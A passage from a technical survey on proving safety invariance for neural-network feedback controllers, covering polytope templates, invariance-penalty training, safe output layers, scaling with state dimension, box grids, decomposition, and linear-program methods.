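The choice of H⁺ also matters. Every choice gives the same motion on the subspace, but the shrunken boxes still contain points off it, where the motion depends on H⁺. The table compares the pseudoinverse, which Harapanahalli and Coogan use for this example, with another valid choice, x₁ = y₁ and x₂ = y₃ − y₁. Each entry is an upper bound on the rate at which the coordinate grows on its upper face, so a negative number means inward motion.

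| Upper face | Exact maximum | Pseudoinverse | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ = 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ = 1 | −2 | −1.33 | −2 |

Both choices prove the hexagon invariant, but neither is exact on every face. All valid choices have the form H† + ηNᵀ, where H† is the pseudoinverse, the columns of N span the left null space of H (so NᵀH = 0), and η is any matrix of the right size. A program can therefore search over η without constraints. Harapanahalli and Coogan found this search crucial in practice.

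The invariance test checks the signs of 2m bounds, one for each face. It applies the embedding system's sign test, from the section on tightening, to the lifted loop at the single point whose coordinates are the lower and upper limits on y. If the polytope passes, it is invariant for the original neural loop.

### Training the controller until the test passes

Because the test is a short differentiable computation, Harapanahalli and Coogan use it to train the controller. To the usual training loss they add a multiple of

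Σᵢ ReLU(rᵢ + ε), summed over all 2m faces,

where rᵢ is the bound on the outward speed at face i and ε is a small safety margin. The penalty vanishes when every bound points inward by at least ε. Training adjusts the network's weights and η together, and it stops at the first iteration where all 2m signs are right. Any network it returns therefore comes with a proof, but it may never reach that point.

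The user chooses H and the offsets before training, and the polytope stays fixed during training. Harapanahalli and Coogan list shaping the polytope as future work.

Their first test is a segway with three state variables and 2% uncertainty in each of 11 physical parameters. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons learns to imitate a linear controller. The template comes from the modal coordinates of the plant linearized under that controller, so it is a parallelotope with six faces and no extra directions. They compare the result with FI-ODE, a 2023 method that trains a network with a Lyapunov function and then checks one of the function's level sets by sampling the boundary.

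| Method | Setup | Training | Separate verification | Volume of the invariant set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding with six faces | 139 s | 11 s | none | 0.0015 |
| FI-ODE | – | 139 s | 2,619 s | 0.158 |

The embedding method was 18 times faster overall than FI-ODE, but its set has about a hundredth of the volume. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that its set is smaller because FI-ODE can shape its own set during training. The comparison shows that the test is fast, but not that a template polytope is a good substitute for a level set. It also gives no evidence about extra directions, since this template has none.

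The second test does use them. In a platoon, each vehicle has a position p and a velocity v, its acceleration saturates smoothly at ±10, and a disturbance changes the acceleration by up to 10%. All vehicles share one network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. The polygon for the first vehicle is

|p| ≤ 0.1, |v| ≤ 0.1 and |p + v| ≤ 0.08,

and those for the other vehicles have the same shape, some of them three or nine times larger.

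When p is 0.1, the third pair of faces limits v to at most −0.02, so the position is already moving inward whatever the controller does. Training only has to handle the remaining faces.

| Vehicles | State variables | Faces | Setup | Training | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 36 s | 7 s | 724 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 64 s | 58 s | 725 |
| 16 | 32 | 96 | 128 s | 170 s | 807 |
| 22 | 44 | 132 | 264 s | 408 s | 890 |
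| 28 | 56 | 168 | 478 s | 1,040 s | 1,267 |

Every run ended with a certified controller, but training aimed only for invariance, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance a controller with another task would lose. The platoon is also an easy case for choosing directions, because every vehicle has the same simple dynamics and one pair of extra faces per vehicle is enough.

### Building the safe set into the controller

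Training with a penalty can stall before the controller is safe. Chung and Kousik avoid this by adding a final layer that replaces any unsafe control input with a safe one. The layer needs a set of states where, from every state in the set, some allowed input keeps the plant inside the set. This set may be a union of polyhedra, but the plant must be piecewise linear with no disturbance.

At each time step, the inputs that keep the next state in the set form another union of polyhedra. If the network's proposal is already in this union, the layer passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, a second network estimates which polyhedron is closest, and the layer moves the proposal to the nearest point of that polyhedron. The next state is therefore in the set whatever the weights are, even before training, so a bad estimate from the second network only hurts performance.

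For a single template polytope and a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu, the rule is simple. The layer picks the input u closest to the network's proposal that satisfies

C(Ax + Bu) ≤ d.

The proof then requires no bound on the network because it involves only the plant and the set. One still has to find d, and a wrong d leaves some states with no acceptable input.

The first experiment repeats the position-velocity test from the 2025 hybrid zonotope paper, with the same safe set and network size. The network must imitate the controller u = −2x₁ − x₂ while keeping the state in the set. Training for imitation alone gave an error of 0.000008, but the state often left the set. Repairing the network with the 2025 method made it safe but raised the error to 0.8. With the safe layer, the error was 0.3. Both safe controllers imitate the target much less accurately, which suggests that the target controller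 and the set are a poor match.

In a harder test, the set came from a network's output instead of a short list of polyhedra, and the layer had to handle between 5,325 and 13,251 polyhedra. No trajectory left the two verified sets. On a third, unverified set, 0.67% of trajectories violated the safety constraints. The layer also must solve an optimization problem at every time step, and Chung and Kousik have tested it only on low-dimensional plants.

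### Whether to change the controller

Changing the controller can make a simple template work. In the two-variable loop, replacing v = −0.4343(x₁ + x₂) with v = −(x₁ + x₂) is enough. Within its limits, the new controller cancels x₁ + x₂, so the next x₂ depends only on the disturbance. The box with half-widths 0.37 and 0.10 is then invariant, whereas no box was invariant under the original controller.

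However, the input limits cap the size of any such box. At the corner where both variables are largest, the strongest available input is −1, so x₂ can stay within its limit only if the half-width in x₁ is at most 0.9. The x₁ faces then limit the half-width in x₂ to 0.51. The new controller already makes a box of this size invariant, so further training cannot enlarge it. No controller with the same input limits can make a centred box with an area above 1.9 invariant, whereas the largest octagon with equal offsets under the original controller has an area of 15.6. The new controller also reacts 2.3 times as strongly to an error in the measured x₁ + x₂, which may matter more to the designer than the shape of the safe set.

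It therefore seems sensible to look for better directions before changing the controller, at least when the linearized loop or a failed face narrows the candidates to a short list. This requires some extra offset computations, but the proof then applies to the controller that engineers have already tuned and tested. An outside inspector can only change the directions, because the controller is not theirs to modify.

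Retraining makes more sense early in a design, or when every workable template would need too many faces. It is also the only remedy when the controller itself is unsafe. If the new controller passes the invariance check, engineers still have to repeat their other tests on it, because the proof shows only that the state stays in the set.

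## How the cost grows with the number of state variables

Every direction added to a template brings another offset to compute at every update. The computing time of a search is therefore roughly

number of faces × number of updates × time for one offset bound.

In the two-variable loop, tightening the octagon to within 0.001 of its limit takes 34 updates of eight faces each, or 272 bounds. With 12 state variables, the octagon template has 288 faces, so 60 updates would take 17,280 bounds. That would take about 17 hours at 3.5 seconds per bound, OvertPoly's average on the TORA benchmark, or about seven minutes at 0.024 seconds per bound, the speed of the leader-follower test. Both speeds come from problems with fewer state variables, so the real times would probably be longer.

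A program can bound all the faces in parallel because each bound uses the same current offsets, but it has to do the updates one after another.

### Counting faces

With n state variables, a box has 2n faces, two per variable. The octagon template adds four directions for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of variables, which gives 2n + 2n(n − 1) = 2n² faces.

Even with these extra faces, the octagon becomes less round as n grows. If every face is at distance 1 from the origin, the corners of a box are at distance √n, and the furthest corners of the octagon are at distance √(n/2) for n ≥ 3. With four state variables, the octagon's furthest corners are at distance 1.41, the same as the corners of a square in the plane.

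The number of state variables can determine whether an octagon is invariant. Suppose that a loop without disturbance rotates the state and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.8. With up to three state variables, an octagon whose offsets all equal 1 is invariant whatever the rotation. With four, some rotations move a corner onto an axis at distance 1.13 from the origin, which is outside the octagon.

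Keeping the corners close to a ball in every dimension takes exponentially many faces. For the corners to lie at most 10% further out than the faces, every direction in space must be within an angle θ of some face direction, where cos θ = 1/1.1. The directions within θ of one face make up at most half of (sin θ)ⁿ⁻¹ of the whole sphere, so the template needs at least

2/(sin θ)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ 2 × 2.4ⁿ⁻¹ faces.

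| State variables | Box | Octagon | Corners within 10% of a ball, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 28 |
| 6 | 12 | 72 | 160 |
| 12 | 24 | 288 | 30,000 |
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 33 million |

The last column gives only lower bounds. In the plane, for instance, the true minimum is 8. A template that is good in every direction is therefore impractical with more than a few state variables, so larger problems need directions chosen for the particular loop.

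### How many updates

For a linear loop, the weights from the exact invariance test give an estimate of the number of updates. Let d* be the limit of tightening, and let H and M hold the best weights at d*, so that d* = Hd* + Me. The same weights are valid for any other offsets, though perhaps not the best ones, so g(d) ≤ Hd + Me. Subtracting the two gives

d⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − d* ≤ H(d⁽ᵏ⁾ − d*).

If every row of H adds up to at most ρ < 1, the largest excess over the limit shrinks by at least the factor ρ at each update. Starting from an excess of E, the offsets are within ε of the limit after at most

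ln(E/ε) / ln(1/ρ) updates, rounded up.

For the octagon, each row of H has one nonzero entry, 0.8. The two-variable loop becomes linear after the second update, when the largest excess is 1.20. The formula then gives 32 more updates to reduce the excess to 0.001, for a total of 34, which matches the number found by calculation.

| Factor per update | Updates to cut the excess by 1,000 |
|---|---|
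| 0.8 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 6,905 |

The formula doesn't include the number of state variables, but it does depend on the loop's slowest-decaying mode. If Av = λv, then HC = CA gives H(Cv) = λ(Cv), so every eigenvalue of A is also an eigenvalue of H. Therefore, no choice of template can make the guaranteed factor smaller than the spectral radius of A. Sampling the same plant twice as often roughly doubles the number of updates, because each step then covers half as much of the decay.

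The number of updates can still grow with the number of state variables when effects pass from one variable to the next. In a chain of n variables where each update sets the first to zero and copies each of the others from the one before it, all the eigenvalues are zero, but a box needs n updates to shrink to a point. A long platoon of vehicles could behave similarly if disturbances pass from one vehicle to the next.

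For a neural loop, the estimate holds once the polytope lies inside one linear piece. Before that, progress can be much slower. In the one-variable loop with the saturating controller, tightening from 4.499 starts only 0.001 below the fixed point at 4.5. The gap grows by a fifth per update, so tightening takes 45 updates to reach the linear range.

Tightening can stop at any update, so ending a slow loop early makes the result less precise but leaves the proof valid. No comparable formula predicts how many updates a repair needs.

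### The cost and looseness of one bound

The worst-case time for exact solving grows quickly with the number of unstable neurons, since 30 of them already allow about a billion combinations of active and inactive states. Harapanahalli and colleagues describe the exact mixed-integer option for linear plants and call it tractable for small networks.

The amount of computation a relaxation needs is predictable. For a network with L layers of N neurons, CROWN needs on the order of L²N³ operations to bound every neuron, and about LN² more for each face. In discrete time, all faces use the same polytope as the input set, so they share the neuron bounds and extra faces add little computation. The continuous-time test uses a different input set for each face, and Harapanahalli and colleagues run the network verification separately on each set.

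The number of state variables affects the quality of these bounds more than their cost. When an unstable neuron's input ranges from −r to r, the top edge of the triangle relaxation lies up to r/2 above the ReLU, so the error is proportional to the range. Over a box with half-width s, a neuron with n equally weighted inputs has a range √n times as wide as over a ball of radius s, or about 4.5 times for n = 20. The wider ranges make more neurons unstable and increase the error from each one.

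Curved plant functions add their own error. In Ye and colleagues' method, the remainder in the plant bound grows with the square of the input range's width, and the gap in the network bound also grows with the width. They therefore split the range into slices and compute bounds on each slice separately.

These errors use up the margin that invariance needs. Take the slanted faces of the octagon in the linear range, where the exact new offset is 0.8r + 0.141. Suppose that a larger network produced the same behaviour but left a relaxation error of κr. The face then passes only if

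0.8r + 0.141 + κr ≤ r.

The smallest octagon that passes has r = 0.71 with no error and r = 1.41 with κ = 0.1. With κ = 0.2, no size passes. A loop that contracts by only 1% per step would fail at every size with an error of 1%.

Shrinking the candidate polytope helps if it makes neurons stable, since a stable neuron causes no error. But the disturbance sets a minimum size, and a polytope of that size may already be too large for the verifier. The usual remedy is to split the polytope, but halving the range of each of the n state variables already gives 2ⁿ parts. Splitting on neurons avoids this growth in n, though its worst case is exponential in the number of unstable neurons.

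### The dimensions reached so far

The table lists the largest published examples found for a neural controller and a fixed list of directions. The list may well be incomplete.

| Study | Loop | State variables | Hidden layers | Template | Controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harapanahalli and Coogan | Platoon of 28 vehicles | 56 | 3 of 32, shared by all vehicles | 168 faces | Trained to fit the set | 1,518 s |
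| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Leader and follower | 8 | 2 of 100 | Parallelotope, 16 faces | Given | 0.38 s for one set |
| Bacci and colleagues | Cruise control | 6 | 2 of 64 | Union of polyhedra, 8 faces each | Given | 171 s on average |
| Harapanahalli and Coogan | Segway | 3 | 2 of 32 | Parallelotope, 6 faces | Trained to fit the set | 150 s |

Song and colleagues also reached six state variables, with boxes in coordinates that a second network had learned.

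The largest example with a controller that already existed has eight state variables. The platoon example has 56, largely because its controller was trained only to fit the set.

In the platoon runs, the number of faces rises by a factor of 7 from 8 to 56 state variables, while the time per training iteration rises from about 0.01 to 0.82 seconds, a factor of 86. The time grows roughly as n to the power 2.3, where n is the number of state variables, which is far from exponential. Each face takes about 12 times as long, probably because the program evaluates a model of the whole platoon for every face.

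### Grids of boxes

Grid methods replace the convex template with a union of small boxes, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 32 divisions per variable, there are about 1,000 boxes for two state variables, a million for four and a billion for six. For the platoon's 56 state variables, even two divisions per variable would give about 7 × 10¹⁶ boxes.

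The two grid methods mentioned earlier are for plants with a free input, not for a fixed neural controller. They keep a box if they find a single input that sends every state in it back into the remaining set. The 2025 method of Li and colleagues searches for this input using interval arithmetic and a mixed-integer program. The program has three binary variables per neuron, plus others that keep the successors out of gaps in the remaining set. The program's size grows linearly with the number of neurons, but its solving time may not. To save memory, the method stores the safe region as larger boxes and divides them only when necessary.

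The August 2026 method of Ye and colleagues replaces the mixed-integer program with a finite list of inputs to try. For each box, it encloses the successors in another box whose sides move linearly with the input. As the input varies, this enclosure can start or stop fitting into the remaining set only when one of its sides crosses a grid line. The crossings divide the input space into regions. Within each region, the enclosure either always fits or never fits, so the method needs to test only one input per region. If no input works, it cuts the state box in two and tries again, down to a minimum width. It removes boxes that still fail at that width.

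Ye and colleagues tested the method on two systems, each with two state variables.

| System | Network's hidden layers | Divisions per variable at the finest width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, steering up to 5° | 8 and 4 neurons | 32 | 0.35 s |
| Lane keeping, steering up to 5° | 8 and 4 neurons | 1,024 | 3.81 s |
| Flow navigation | 3 of 256 neurons | 1,024 | 79.5 s |
| Flow navigation | 3 of 256 neurons | 2,048 | 245.1 s |
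| Flow navigation | 3 of 256 neurons | 4,096 | 2,056.3 s |

In the lane-keeping test, a full grid at the finest width would have 1,024 times as many boxes as one at the coarsest, but the time rose only 11-fold. Large boxes that pass at once need no further cuts, so most of the small boxes end up near the edge of the set. This helps less with more state variables, because the edge of an n-dimensional set has n − 1 dimensions. In the flow navigation test, the last doubling of the resolution multiplied the time by 8.4, although a full grid would have had only four times as many boxes.

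Each check would be easier with a fixed controller, since the method would only have to bound the successors of each box. But the number of boxes would still be the obstacle, so grids seem best suited to loops with two or three state variables whose invariant sets have awkward shapes.

### Directions only where variables interact

The octagon template relates every pair of variables, but in many plants each variable affects only a few others. If the template pairs each variable with only k others, it needs 2n(k + 1) faces. For n = 20 and k = 2, that is 120 faces instead of 800. The nonzero entries of the linearized plant show which pairs to include.

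A neural controller complicates this because its output may depend on every state variable. Adding faces for every pair of variables would bring back the full octagon. It is often enough to add one pair of faces per control input, in the direction that the linearized controller responds to. In the two-variable loop, this direction is x₁ + x₂, which the failed hexagon was missing. The number of faces then still grows linearly with n if the number of inputs does.

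Sparse templates have worked best for neural loops so far. The custom template for cruise control and the platoon's polytope are both sparse. The platoon's polytope has 168 faces, whereas the full octagon template for 56 state variables would have 6,272.

A more drastic option is to fix the number of faces at the minimum. Control theorists call the resulting sets low-complexity polytopes, and the standard example is a parallelotope, which has 2n faces. This worked with a neural controller in the leader-follower and segway tests. However, a system with a weakly damped oscillation may need hundreds of faces, and a sparse or low-complexity template can't remove that need.

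### Splitting the loop into parts

Another way to slow the growth is to divide the state into parts and give each part its own small polytope. One then proves, for each part j, that if part j and all its neighbours are in their polytopes, part j will still be in its polytope Sⱼ after the next step, whatever the disturbance.

If this holds for every part, the combined set S₁ × S₂ × … × S_N is invariant. The argument for each part relies on its neighbours only for their current states, and its conclusion is about the next step, so the reasoning is not circular. If all parts start in their polytopes, they stay there by induction.

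For N parts with two variables each, separate octagons need 8N faces in total, while a single octagon template for the whole loop needs 8N². Each bound also involves only one part and its neighbours, so the computation per bound need not grow with N.

The weakness is that the combined set treats the parts as independent. If each variable of the two-variable loop were its own part, the combined set would be a box, and no box is invariant for that loop. Variables that correct each other must therefore stay in the same part. In cruise control, for example, one part should have the distance between the cars as a variable.

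The platoon's invariant polytope has this combined form, since it is a product of 28 hexagons. Each vehicle's controller reads the states of at most three vehicles, so checking one vehicle would involve at most six state variables. Harapanahalli and Coogan didn't split the proof this way. Doing so should keep the time per face roughly constant as the platoon grows, but the idea still needs to be tested on neural loops.

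### Linear programs for large linear systems

*Computing control invariant sets in high dimension is easy* (Fiacchini and Alamir, 2018) computes control invariant sets for linear plants with 30 state variables and 15 inputs. The plants have no disturbance, and the inputs can be chosen freely within their limits.

The approach starts from a simple set Ω, such as a box. Ω doesn't have to be invariant, but from every state in Ω, some sequence of N inputs must bring the state back to Ω after exactly N steps. The convex hull of the states that can reach Ω in at most N steps is then a control invariant set. Under mild conditions on the plant, any starting shape can be scaled to meet this requirement for some N.

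It is hard to check the return without constructing the set of states that can return. Constructing that set requires adding polytopes together or projecting them onto fewer variables, and the computation needed rises steeply with dimension. In Fiacchini and Alamir's trials, projecting a random polytope from 10 dimensions to 5 took over 40 seconds, and projecting one from 12 to 6 took over 15 minutes.

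Keeping the N inputs as extra unknowns and applying Farkas' lemma turns the check into one linear program. In effect, the program looks for a rule that makes each input a linear function of the starting state. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a return may require a nonlinear rule. With boxes for Ω and the input limits, the 30-variable problem with N = 10 has about 54,000 unknowns. That is large but solvable, whereas checking the box corner by corner could take a billion linear programs.

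This method doesn't work with a neural controller, because the state after N steps is no longer a linear function of the inputs and the starting state. Trodden's single linear program has the same restriction. Its size grows moderately, with m² inequalities linking the faces, which comes to 640,000 for the octagon template with 20 state variables.

The idea of returning after several steps also works for neural loops. No box is invariant for the two-variable loop, but two steps within its linear range turn the state by 90 degrees and multiply its distance from the origin by 0.64. If the state starts in the square with |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1, both variables are within 0.86 of zero after two steps, even with the worst disturbance. The union of the square and its one-step successors is therefore invariant. If these successors, which reach 1.23 in each variable, are also safe, four faces are enough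 to prove safety.

Using N-step bounds reduces the number of faces but makes each bound harder to compute accurately. An N-step bound covers N copies of the network, so there are N times as many neurons and relaxation errors can build up further. The method is most useful when a template would otherwise need many more directions and the network is small enough to bound accurately over several steps.
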